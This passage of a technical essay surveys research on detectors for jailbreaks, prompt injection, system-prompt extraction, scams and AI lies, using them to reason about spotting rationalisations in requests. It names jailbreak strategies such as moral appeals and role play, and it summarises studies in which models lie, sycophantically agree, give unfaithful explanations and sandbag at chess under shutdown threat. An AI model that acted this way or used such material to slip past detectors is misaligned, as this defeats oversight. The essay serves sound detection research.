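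*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses one set of unseen attacks with harmless lookalikes and another without them. The same comparison can be informative for rationalisations, because a detector that did well only without the lookalikes would probably be reacting to the presence of any reason.

### What prompting alone can do

Even on a clean test, a high score doesn't show that the training helped, because the original model may already be able to recognise the held-out strategy when asked. The developer therefore needs to compare the detector with a prompted baseline, which is the same or another model given instructions but no fine-tuning.

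Here is an example with invented numbers, all at the same false-alarm rate:

| | Known strategies | Held-out strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned detector | 95% | 70% |
| Same model, prompted | 72% | 68% |

The second row shows that training added 23 points on known strategies but only two on held-out ones, the strategies that measure generalisation. Without that row, 70% would look like respectable generalisation. Even the two-point gain could be chance, because with 1,000 held-out examples for each rate, the standard error of the difference is about two points.

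The size of the benefit also depends on the prompt. Fomin asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, to detect hidden instructions, using four different prompts:

| Method | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Instruction that names the attack type | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Instruction with three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Model told to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
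| Trained classifier | 68.2% | 3.4% |

Training seems to add 57 points compared with the plain instruction, but to lose 25 compared with the security analyst. The fairest comparison is with the three-example prompt, which has nearly the same false-alarm rate, and training scores 22 points higher than that prompt.

Prompted models often answer only yes or no, which makes it hard to match false-alarm rates. Liu scored each input by the probability that the model gave to "yes" relative to "no", so that a prompted model could have a threshold like any other detector. At a 1% false-alarm rate, two small prompted models caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks in two agent benchmarks. The best dedicated detector caught 82% in one benchmark and all of the attacks in the other.

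The developer should try several prompts, choose between them using only known strategies, and include a current model among the baselines. If a newer model with a good prompt detects new strategies as well as the fine-tuned detector does, the developer has little reason to maintain the detector for that purpose, though it may still be cheaper to run.

### How many flags would be correct

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common rationalisations are. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests that come with a reason, and 1% of the reasons are rationalisations. A detector with 95% detection and 5% false alarms would then flag

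- 950 of the 1,000 rationalised requests, and
- 4,950 of the 99,000 sound ones.

Only 16% of the flags would be correct. If everyone started using a new strategy that the detector caught 70% of the time, the detector would raise 700 correct flags and still raise 4,950 wrong ones.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are rationalisations, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

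$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

In the first example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for half the flags to be correct. Even if the assistant asked for evidence instead of refusing, employees would get thousands of unnecessary questions.

### Jailbreak detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) evaluated four detectors at these low rates. The detectors look for jailbreaks in a model's internal signals, and the researchers tested each one on four language models and twelve families of jailbreak.

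They set thresholds to allow 5% false alarms on a curated set of harmless instructions. When they applied these thresholds to prompts from real users, a detector called MTK flagged between 12% and 27% of the harmless ones, depending on the language model. False alarms also exceeded 5% in most of the other cases. An office detector with a threshold based on curated examples could easily have the same problem with real mail.

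The researchers then reset the thresholds using real users' prompts, which brought false alarms back to about 5%. Detection rates differed greatly between families. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family but detected only 0.2% of its prompts, because the attacks mostly scored higher than harmless prompts but still below the threshold. In such cases, a small change in the threshold can greatly change the detection rate. On Llama-2, detection of the same family rose from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

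Results like MTK's were common. In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and language model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20%. With false alarms limited to 1%, no internal detector averaged more than 41.6% detection across the twelve families. At those rates, the 100,000 requests above would produce 416 correct flags and 990 wrong ones.

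MTK might have failed because all the prompts in the released version of the missed family shared a single underlying request. Tehabsim and colleagues built a new version with 850 different requests. On Llama-3, MTK still detected only 0.7% of them, so the shared request did not explain the failure.

MTK compares each new prompt with 1,600 harmful and harmless reference prompts. The researchers also replaced an eighth of these with prompts that resembled the missed family but did not appear in the test. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On another model, Mistral, the same replacement lowered both rates. If the reference data had included those prompts from the start without the researchers knowing, the detector on Llama-3 would have appeared to generalise perfectly to a new family.

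### How many examples, and how many strategies

A perfect score on a small sample is weak evidence. If the true miss rate is $m$, the probability of no misses in $n$ independent examples is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a detector misses none of ten examples, its true miss rate could be as high as about 26%. With 100 examples and no misses, that limit falls to about 3%. The same calculation applies to false alarms, so showing that their rate is below 1% requires at least 299 sound requests with no false alarms.

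The examples have to be independent, because ten paraphrases of "nobody reads these forms" attached to the same request provide little more information than one.

Adding more examples of one strategy also doesn't show how the detector would handle a different one. Tehabsim and colleagues note that their own confidence intervals reflect the limited number of prompts in the families they tested, but not the uncertainty about unseen kinds of jailbreak.

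To generalise about strategies, the developer has to use the number of strategies tested as the sample size. If a detector passes on all four held-out strategies, and these are a random sample of everything people might come up with, the same formula shows that it could still fail on up to 53% of strategies. Passing on all twelve of Kaptein and van Helvoort's techniques would lower the bound to 22%, and a bound below 10% would require 29 strategies. These figures are if anything too optimistic, because published lists contain only strategies that researchers have already thought of.

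### What a near-perfect score on held-out attacks shows

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports an almost perfect result in a leave-one-out test. Its detector is meant to stop people from extracting a system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a chatbot. Some attackers do this through a long series of related queries, each of which can look innocent. The detector links each query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough, and a classifier then judges the resulting graph.

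The researchers left each of four families of attack out of training in turn, then tested the classifier on the missing family. Each test used about 2,000 graphs, half of them from attacks. The classifier detected every attack graph from three of the families and 99.90% from the fourth, for a mean of 99.98%, with no false alarms. The samples are too large for chance to explain these results.

But the classifier receives only the strength of each link and how the links connect, not the words of the queries. Attacks from all four families may produce the same pattern, in which one query after another closely resembles an earlier one. The held-out family would then be a new method of attack that produces a pattern the classifier has already trained on. This generalisation is still useful, because the detector should also catch a fifth family that produces the pattern. However, it gives no reason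 to expect success against an attacker who sends only a few queries, and Nayan and colleagues say that very short sessions may escape early detection.

The training may also have contributed less than the score suggests. Before the classifier receives a graph, a statistical filter that doesn't learn from examples of attacks picks out groups of queries with unusually high total similarity. In a separate experiment on three sets of conversations, a detector that judged each query by its wording caught 69% of attacks, and adding the filter raised this to 100%. The trained classifier then mainly reduced false alarms, from 6.7% to 3.2% on one of the sets. The leave-one-out results don't include the filter alone or a prompted model as a baseline, so they don't show how much of the 99.98% came from training on the other families.

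The absence of false alarms in the leave-one-out test is similarly limited, because the harmless prompts came from the same pool as those in training. Only the attacks were new. When the researchers mixed attacks with various kinds of harmless traffic, the full system's false-alarm rate reached 3.4%.

A near-perfect score on held-out rationalisations would be open to the same doubts. It would show that the strategies share some feature the detector can use, but the developer would need the controls and a baseline to find out whether that feature was the bad reason. Such a high score would also be suspicious because people who label manipulation or moralising language agree only moderately well, and labels for rationalisations are unlikely to be much more consistent. A detector that matched such labels 99.98% of the time would probably be using something other than the quality of the reasons,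 unless the developer had kept only the cases on which every annotator agreed.

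## Do classifiers trained on some strategies recognise the others?

No published study appears to fine-tune a model on labelled rationalisations and then test it on a justification strategy withheld from training. Researchers could run a rough version of this test with existing data. The news classifier in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* covers 23 persuasion techniques in six groups, one of which is named "justification". Researchers could train a detector without one technique from that group, or without the whole group, and count how many of the withheld examples it still flags as persuasion. The published evaluation includes three languages that were absent from training, but no new techniques.

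One obstacle is that some techniques are rare. *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* leaves out seven of the 23 techniques because each makes up less than 2% of the training instances. One of the seven is appeal to popularity, the label that fits "everyone does it".

### New sources and new scams

Researchers who study propaganda and manipulation have more often tested classifiers on unseen sources than on unseen techniques. *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (2020) describes a 2017 classifier by Rashkin and colleagues that sorted articles into trusted news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda. It did well only on articles from outlets in its training data. In 2019, Barrón and colleagues confirmed that such a classifier may learn to identify the outlet instead of the propaganda, and called for tests on outlets not in the training data.

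Scam detection has a similar problem, which is relevant because many scammers falsely claim authority, for example by pretending to write from a bank. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 1,200 messages labelled "scam", "clean" or "uncertain". It classified 59% of their test messages correctly, but only 39% of 59,991 messages from a security company. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model that they prompted without fine-tuning, scored about 60% on both. Always answering "scam" would have scored 52% on the company's messages, which is 13 points above BERT and only about eight below Llama.

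Topcuoglu and colleagues conclude that large language models generalise better to unseen scams. But the company's messages came from a new source, had a different mix of labels, and may not have contained any new kind of scam. The comparison also can't separate the effects of fine-tuning and size.

In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) withheld whole categories of scam from training. They fine-tuned two small models to investigate suspicious websites, using examples from seven categories, and tested the system on those seven and five more. Two of the new categories, impersonating a bank and impersonating a government agency, consist of false authority claims. The test had 1,551 scam sites and 1,500 legitimate ones offering comparable services, and overall accuracy was above 96%.

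That overall figure is weak evidence about the new categories, because only 308 of the scam sites belonged to them. A system could miss more than a third of those sites and still reach 96%. The new categories were also not completely new, because the instructions used to create the training examples defined all 31 scam types in a consumer organisation's glossary.

If a site claims to act for a government agency, the system can also search the web for an official record of the connection. The same check works whichever authority the scammer invokes. A developer worried about new false authority claims may therefore benefit more from giving the assistant access to approval records than from adding training examples.

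Fallacy detection is closer to the subject, since a fallacy is an argument whose reasons don't support its conclusion. *CoCoLoFa* (2024) describes detectors fine-tuned on news comments with eight types of fallacy. The researchers then ran them on real comments from the *New York Times*, in which an expert found several other types. They scored each model twice, once counting comments with the extra types as fallacious and once as not fallacious.

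Prompted language models beat all the fine-tuned ones, but their F1 was only 0.34 under the second scoring. The low score isn't necessarily due to a failure to generalise, because a model would have lost points for correctly recognising an unlisted fallacy.

### Withholding moral arguments from a jailbreak classifier

The nearest published test of a held-out justification strategy comes from Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*. They fine-tuned BERT to distinguish 1,483 jailbreaks, taken from two collections, from 13,735 ordinary prompts. They also sorted the jailbreaks by strategy. Most strategies involve some pretence, such as asking the model to play a character. But one, which they call "ethical appeal", is a moral reframing that gives the model a strong moral argument for breaking its safety rules.

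In the first experiment, the researchers split the data at random, so every strategy could appear in both training and testing. Over 30 runs, the classifier missed an average of 1.7% of jailbreaks. They then withheld five strategies, one at a time, training a classifier on everything else and testing it on the withheld strategy.

| Withheld strategy | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a character | 4% | 0.99 |
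| Posing as a superior model | 0% | 1.00 |
| Pretended administrator access | 0% | 1.00 |
| Simulated jailbreak | 4% | 0.99 |
| Ethical appeal | 8% | 0.99 |

Hawkins and colleagues explain these results by similarity. The three strategies in the middle of the table belong to one group, privilege escalation, so whenever the researchers withheld one, the other two stayed in training. They argue that ethical appeal had the highest miss rate because its meaning is the most distinct from the rest. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit every row. Even with two closely related strategies in training, the classifier missed simulated jailbreaks as often as it missed character prompts, which were the most common type and so left the smallest training set when withheld.

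The classifier missed only 8% of ethical appeals, although that strategy was left out of its training. It probably flagged them because of some feature they share with other jailbreaks. It can hardly have learned to recognise bad moral arguments, because the strategies left in training mostly rely on pretence rather than argument.

Shared wording might explain why a classifier recognises strategies it wasn't trained on. In the paper's keyword analysis, jailbreaks often mention OpenAI, guidelines and ethics, and they are more likely than ordinary prompts to name OpenAI. Words about ethics also appear outside ethical appeals. In one role-play prompt that the paper quotes, a fictional AI declares that it doesn't care about ethics. A classifier trained on prompts like that could flag a moral argument about OpenAI's guidelines because of its wording, without evaluating the argument.

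The reported accuracy of 99%, with roughly one jailbreak to nine ordinary prompts, implies a false-alarm rate below 1%. But this low rate doesn't rule out the shortcut, because ordinary prompts seldom ask a model to set a rule aside for a moral reason. To expose it, the test would have needed legitimate requests that do, such as one from an employee who asks to see a restricted safety record because colleagues may be in danger.

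Problems with the labels would also tend to make the miss rate on ethical appeals look too low. People labelled only ten ethical appeals by hand. A set of classifiers with an accuracy of just over 80% labelled the remaining jailbreaks, so some ethical appeals probably stayed in the training data under other labels, and some prompts in the ethical-appeal test probably used a different strategy. A prompt could also have several labels. If a moral argument came inside a role play, the classifier could have detected it from the role play alone.

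The paper doesn't report how many ethical appeals were in the test, so it is hard to know whether 8% really differs from 1.7%. Two misses in 25 prompts would give 8% with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 26%, so the whole difference could be chance. Eight misses in 100 would also give 8%, but with an interval from about 4% to 15%. Even if the difference is real, ethical appeals may be harder to detect in general. Hawkins and colleagues did not check this by testing a classifier trained with ethical appeals on the same prompts.

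### When the negatives are attacks too

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) found much worse transfer on a harder task. It used probes of a model's internal activity to predict whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed. The failed attempts are jailbreaks too, so a probe can't do well just by detecting that a prompt looks like one.

The researchers trained probes on nine of the ten most successful types of attack and tested them on the tenth, withholding each type in turn. Mean accuracy on the withheld type was typically under 70%, and few probes exceeded 80%. Accuracy was often below that of random guessing, which means that features associated with success in the other nine types were associated with failure in the tenth. The probes transferred consistently better on a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different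 features of a prompt.

These results aren't directly comparable with the BERT classifier's, because whether an attack succeeds depends on the model as well as the prompt. But we would expect them if much of the BERT classifier's success came from recognising the general look of a jailbreak. A useful rationalisation detector would have to make something like the harder comparison, since sound requests also come with reasons.

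### Separating the goal from the framing

In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) built a detector based on the distinction between a request's goal (what the user wants) and its framing (how the user presents it). When the factory employee asks for a false date because "it saves jobs", the false date is the goal and the appeal to jobs is part of the framing.

GPT-4.1 wrote prompts that combined one goal with several framings and one framing with several goals. With the bare goals added, the set had 6,269 prompts. The researchers then trained a small network to turn a language model's internal activity into two sets of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training made the goal numbers more similar for prompts with the same goal, and the framing numbers more similar for prompts with the same framing. Their detector, FrameShield, measures how unusual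 a prompt's framing numbers are compared with those of about 1,200 harmless prompts, and flags the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold.

FrameShield's accuracy ranged from 58% to 94% across eight language models and two versions of the detector. In most cases it beat the best earlier method of the same type.

The paper also reports an out-of-distribution test that withholds categories of goal, such as fraud or misinformation, from training. The same framings can appear in both the training and test data, so the test measures whether FrameShield recognises familiar framings on a new topic. To test a new justification strategy, the researchers would have to withhold a kind of framing, for example by training on fictional scenarios and testing on moral arguments.

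On new goals, accuracy fell in nine of the 16 combinations of model and detector version and rose in seven. The largest fall was from 94% to 65%. Farzam and colleagues' method only partially separates framing from goal. In Llama-3-8B, the framing accounted for 22% of the variation in the framing numbers and the goal for 18%. A change of goal can therefore easily affect the result, although Farzam and colleagues argue that FrameShield should generalise to new goals automatically because it uses only the framing.

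Even perfect separation would not be enough to detect rationalisations. A detector could identify an employee's claim of permission from the framing alone, but it would also need the goal to determine whether the permission would justify the act.

### Detecting that an attack is new

A developer could also try to detect when people start using a new strategy, and then collect examples of it. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a stream of attack prompts comes from a method outside a known set.

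For each prompt $X$ and each known method $k$, they calculate $p_k(X)$, which is roughly the share of stored prompts from that method that are at least as unusual for the method as $X$ is. A value of 0.5 means that $X$ is typical of the method, and 0.01 means that it would be a rare example. Their detector, Persist-3, turns these values into evidence against each method, averages the evidence over the last ten prompts, and keeps the smallest average:

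$$C_t = \min_k \; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=t-9}^{t} -\log p_k(X_r)$$

$C_t$ is large only when none of the known methods explains the recent prompts. Persist-3 raises an alarm when $C_t$ stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

The researchers withheld each of eleven attack methods in turn, using four language models and several random splits of the data, for 330 runs in total. In the main test, each stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the withheld method halfway through.

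| | Persist-3 | Detector using the whole stream |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the unseen method | 46% | 65% |
| 95% confidence interval | 34–63% | 49–79% |
| Alarms when switching between known methods | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Neither detector raised an alarm in any of the 1,835 streams whose prompts all came from one known method. But even with 500 prompts from the new method, the better detector missed it about a third of the time. The confidence intervals are wide because the number of methods is small.

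Some methods were far easier to detect than others, and the difference depended on how close each one was to its nearest known relative. Qian and colleagues define the separation of an unseen method $Q$ as

$$\Delta_*(Q) = \min_k \left( \mathbb{E}_Q[-\log p_k(X)] - \tau \right)$$

where $\tau$ is the alarm threshold. This is the margin by which the average evidence against the most similar known method exceeds the threshold. Across the eleven methods, its correlation with the detection rate was 0.98. Such a high correlation is less surprising than it looks, because the separation uses the same scores and threshold as the detector. The paper also proves a lower bound on detection when the separation is positive. Under this bound, the number of prompts sufficient for a given detection rate is proportional to $1/\Delta_*^2$, so halving the separation quadruples it.

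An attack that resembles a known method is harder to identify as new but should be easier for an ordinary jailbreak detector to catch, so each kind of detector could catch attacks that the other misses. Adding the researchers' monitors to an existing defence called MTK raised the share of previously successful attacks it intercepted from 40% to between 47% and 50%. Adding them to another defence raised the share from 30% to between 37% and 40%. These figures hold only if sending a prompt for stricter review always prevents the harmful answer. The monitors also sent an extra 8% to 16% of the prompts in the tested streams to review.

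Detecting new strategies would be harder in an office. Every prompt in these streams is an attack, so the experiment can't show how often the monitor would mistake an ordinary change in office mail, such as the start of audit season, for a new strategy. Persist-3 also needs twelve consecutive prompts from the new method before its decision depends on that method alone, but an employee who wants to backdate a form may send only one message.

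### What predicts transfer between strategies

The best predictor of transfer in these experiments is similarity to the training data, but the arguments themselves don't have to be similar. The four attack families in Nayan and colleagues' leave-one-out test probably shared a pattern of closely related queries, and the jailbreaks that BERT caught may have shared a vocabulary and a template. In both tests, the harmless examples apparently lacked the shared feature, so the detector could use it to catch new types of attack. A shared feature is much less useful if legitimate requests have it too.

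Published lists of justification strategies may not predict which strategies a classifier will recognise after training on others. Kaptein and van Helvoort put "everyone does it" and "compliance approved it" in the same subtechnique, but the two share hardly any words. Whether training on one helps a classifier recognise the other depends on how similarly the underlying model represents them. A developer could measure that similarity first, then test whether it predicts the miss rate for each held-out strategy. The similarity measure should not be the classifier's own score, because that score also determines the miss rate and the two would be partly related by construction.

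On this account, some strategies should be harder to recognise than others. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) lists two that criminologists added to Sykes and Matza's original five. One is the defence of necessity, as in "we had no choice, the auditor comes tomorrow". It resembles denial of responsibility, so a detector trained on that technique would have a good chance of catching it. The other is postponement, which means putting off moral concern until later. "I'll correct the date after the audit" doesn't invoke an authority or a value, or deny the harm, and it sounds much like an honest promise to attach the signed log after lunch. A detector that relies on resemblance will probably miss the postponement or flag both messages.

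## Why did fine-tuned lie detectors fail on new kinds of lie?

One study of lies tested transfer more fully than the jailbreak studies did. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to recognise some kinds of lie, tested them on other kinds, and compared the results with prompting. Language models also generated the lies, and a response counted as a lie if the model that produced it said something it knew was false.

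### Making models lie

To find out what a model believed, the researchers first asked it a question neutrally. They then asked again under pressure, such as a threat or a role to play, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. GPT-5 reviewed these cases with the correct answers in front of it. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models, in 12 settings. These included:

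- factual lies, as when a model acting as a family's publicist denies a criminal conviction that it confirms when asked plainly
- sandbagging, or hiding an ability, as when a model threatened with shutdown for playing chess too well chooses the worse move
- unfaithful explanations, as when a model picks an answer because it has a star beside it, then gives a reason that never mentions the star
- sycophancy, where a model abandons its stated belief to agree with the user
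- role play, as when a model playing a company spokesperson blames a recall on packaging instead of contamination.

The researchers then fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family. Each training example was a transcript followed by a question such as "Did you lie?", and the model had to predict one letter, A for yes or B for no. They trained on half the types of lie and tested on the other half.

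| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 on trained types, before fine-tuning | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 on trained types, after fine-tuning | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 on withheld types, after fine-tuning | 0.70–0.75 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted only | 0.98–0.99 |

Hopkins and colleagues report that fine-tuning barely beat prompting on the withheld types of lie. The size of the gain depends on the prompt, because Gemma-3-27B's scores without fine-tuning ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 across question wordings and types of lie.

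The gap between 0.95 and 0.70–0.75 is larger in practice than it looks. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, the detection rate $D$ at a false-alarm rate $F$ is

$$D = \Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) - \Phi^{-1}(1-F)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 5% false alarms, an AUROC of 0.95 means catching about 75% of lies, while 0.70 to 0.75 means catching only 18% to 24%.

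Qwen3-235B is much larger than any Gemma 3 model. It appears to have been judging its own lies, so it and Gemma were not tested on identical transcripts. But its score left so little room for improvement that the researchers' experiments with fine-tuning larger models were inconclusive. Researchers at Anthropic had also found that simply asking a model to classify its own statements was a strong baseline.

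### What transferred to what

Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on others. Training on false claims of inability in a task with ASCII characters (plain text symbols) also helped detect sandbagging at chess, which was nearly impossible to detect after training on other lies. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the detector had learned something about claimed inability, but the chess prompts also printed the board in ASCII characters, so it may have been responding partly to the format.

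Training on factual lies did not carry over to role play, even though both sets of scenarios came from the same benchmark. Combining more datasets didn't help with kinds of lie left out of training either. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 training steps (about 400 examples), and it was limited to the kinds of lie in the training data. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did.

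This agrees with an earlier result from Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report that probes trained on statements made under honest and dishonest instructions were near chance on most of the benchmark's seven datasets, at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers. In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although they have shown that they know it. On that dataset, one probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12, which means it usually gave honest answers a higher score than lies.

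Al Zami and colleagues show how wording can mislead a detector in this dataset. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. They also had the model play characters who falsely denied knowing something and characters who were honest about what they knew, then built a detector from the difference in its internal activity. This detector flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials.

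The researchers then compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On these, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.71. This was within the range they obtained from random directions in the model's activity, so it is not evidence that the detector worked on these replies.

Another of their detectors did better because they built it with fixed wording, putting the same denial after questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could. On the identical replies, this detector scored 0.79 on Llama, above the random range. It also succeeded on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies. This is some evidence for putting the same phrases in both bad and sound requests when training a rationalisation detector.

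### Does a more varied training set help?

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three, then tested them on four Liars' Bench datasets. The best type of training data varied with the test dataset and the model layer the probe read, but it was never the mixture. Moustafa and colleagues did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

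By contrast, the probe trained on every type of lie in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* worked even on sycophantic lies, where probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of only about 0.55. The two results are compatible, because the successful probe's training data included sycophantic lies. They suggest that training on varied lies helps a detector recognise those kinds of lie, but not necessarily others.

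The same paper predicts transfer by measuring how similarly two probes rank the test data, based on the directions they use in the model's internal activity. This measure explained 98% of the variation in performance between pairs of datasets. Computing it requires a probe trained on each type of lie, so a developer could use it to find out which known justification strategies resemble each other, but not to predict performance on a strategy with no labelled examples.

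### Three possible causes

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure, and only some of their reasoning applies to a rationalisation in a user's request.

**Models may not know what caused their answers.** If a model chose the starred option without knowing that the star influenced it, its explanation could be an honest guess, and training it to answer "yes, I lied" would require information it doesn't have. Consistent with this, models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?"

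Lack of self-knowledge doesn't fully explain the failure. The star is visible in the transcript, so a model could learn to spot the star's influence as an outside reader would.

Training can transfer widely when the relevant information is available to the model. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples, half of which had it admit a factual mistake. They then gave it an objective in its instructions, told it to keep the objective secret, and questioned it after a long task. The original model always denied having a secret objective. After fine-tuning, its answers identified whether it had one with an F1 score of 0.98 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and it falsely confessed at most 1% of the time. Because the objective was in its instructions, the model only had to become more willing to reveal it, which is a different task from learning to recognise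 a new kind of lie.

Judging someone else's request requires no introspection, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. But detectors can fail to transfer even when no introspection is needed. In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of a small model, FLAN-T5, on true and false statements written by people. The table shows the model's accuracy.

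| Statements tested | Trained on the same kind | Trained on the other two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 81–83% | 49–53% |
| Memories | 77–81% | 54–55% |
| Plans | 71–72% | 55–56% |

The larger version averaged 79% accuracy when trained on all three kinds together, so it could learn them all at once. One reason for the poor transfer may be that a clue to lying in one kind of statement can be a clue to truth in another. Truthful opinions averaged 67 words and false ones 51, and truthful memories were also longer than false ones. But truthful plans averaged 47 words and false ones 54. A detector that had learned from opinions and memories to classify short statements as false would tend to get plans wrong.

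Some of the labelled lies may be automatic responses to a cue. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) compare such responses to an opossum playing dead, which misleads predators without planning to. They give the example of a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user called Alice, which probably isn't trying to make her believe anything. Similarly, a model that is unsure of an answer may change it when a user disagrees, without aiming to mislead. If the training labels mix such cases with deliberate deception, the examples may share little beyond the cue.

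The labels in this experiment could not separate the two. The GPT-5 judge had instructions to look for conflict between the model's answer and the evidence, and not to infer intent. This makes the labels easier to check, but they provide little evidence about whether the model had a plan.

This matters much less for rationalisations, at least under the definition used here. "Everyone does it" fails to justify a false inspection date whether the employee says it out of habit or chose it to persuade the assistant. The difficulty returns only if annotators judge the employee's sincerity instead of the reason given.

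A model's beliefs might change when it plays a role, such as a spokesperson. Its statement about the recall would then contradict its earlier answer without being a lie, and a detector trained with that statement wrongly labelled as a lie might learn to recognise the change of context.

Smith and colleagues found signs that this can happen. When they told Google's Gemini that it was another model, Qwen, they found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen under normal questioning. But in more theatrical scenarios, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always worked. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving likewise conclude that many models trained to lie do not demonstrably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes both the successes and failures of lie detectors hard to interpret.

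Whether a reason is good doesn't depend on the user's private beliefs, so this problem doesn't carry over directly. Context still matters, because it can change what the user is doing. An employee who is writing a fraud-training exercise and asks for a sample message that says "backdate it, everyone does it" isn't offering that excuse for a real false record. Annotators can usually see this from the request.

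### Noisy labels and a narrow form of training

GPT-5 changed about 25% of the labels when it reviewed them, and 46% of those for self-sycophancy, in which a model favours statements presented as its own. The new labels are probably better but far from certain. GPT-5's agreement with one human annotator ranged from 60% to 100% across seven categories, with at most ten examples in each.

Random errors in the labels can't easily explain the results, because they would also have lowered the score on familiar types, which reached 0.95. Systematic errors are a more serious possibility. If "lie" effectively meant "agreed with the user" in one setting and "denied an ability" in another, a detector could learn each rule almost perfectly without learning anything that would help it detect other kinds of lie.

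The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. In this experiment $r$ was 16 and $\alpha$ was 32. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, this means training 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The correction was clearly large enough to learn the familiar lies, but updating all the weights might have led to different generalisation.

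Training on single-letter answers may also have encouraged shortcuts, since the model never had to explain what was false. Training with written reasons might work better, though this experiment doesn't test that. The models date from 2025, and the results may not hold for today's much stronger models.

### How similar are lies and rationalisations?

A lie depends on what the speaker believes, while a rationalisation depends on how the stated reason relates to the act. The same employee can therefore produce one without the other. In each row of the table, the employee wants the inspection form backdated.

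| What the employee says | Lie? | Rationalisation? |
|---|---|---|
| "Everyone does it", which is true | No | Yes |
| "Compliance approved it", which the employee knows is false | Yes | Yes |
| "Compliance approved it", which the employee wrongly believes | No | Yes |
| "I haven't seen the form", which the employee knows is false | Yes | No |

In the last case the employee offers no reason for changing the date, so there is nothing to count as a rationalisation.

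Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, so the words alone may not reveal it. For *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to argue for a statement and report whether they believed it, and counted an argument as deceptive if it went against the writer's belief. Models that did well on older collections of lies performed close to chance on these arguments. Velutharambath and colleagues attribute much of the earlier success to quirks in how researchers had collected the older data.

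A rationalisation detector doesn't have to solve this problem. If two employees justify a false date on an inspection record by writing "it saves jobs", one sincerely and one cynically, the argument is equally bad in both cases. The detector can assess it from the request and general knowledge of what such records are for. This is a reason to expect rationalisation detectors to transfer better than lie detectors did, at least for excuses and moral reframings.

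False authority claims are much closer to lies, because a detector may need facts that aren't in the message, though it can sometimes make an informed guess. In its report on a 2026 lie-detection competition, the research group EleutherAI describes a test with 120 trivia questions. A model had consistently answered half of them correctly and half incorrectly, but the researchers gave every question the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. Three other models still distinguished false denials from honest ones, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They probably used their own knowledge to guess what the first model knew, because whether one of them could answer the question predicted false denials even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

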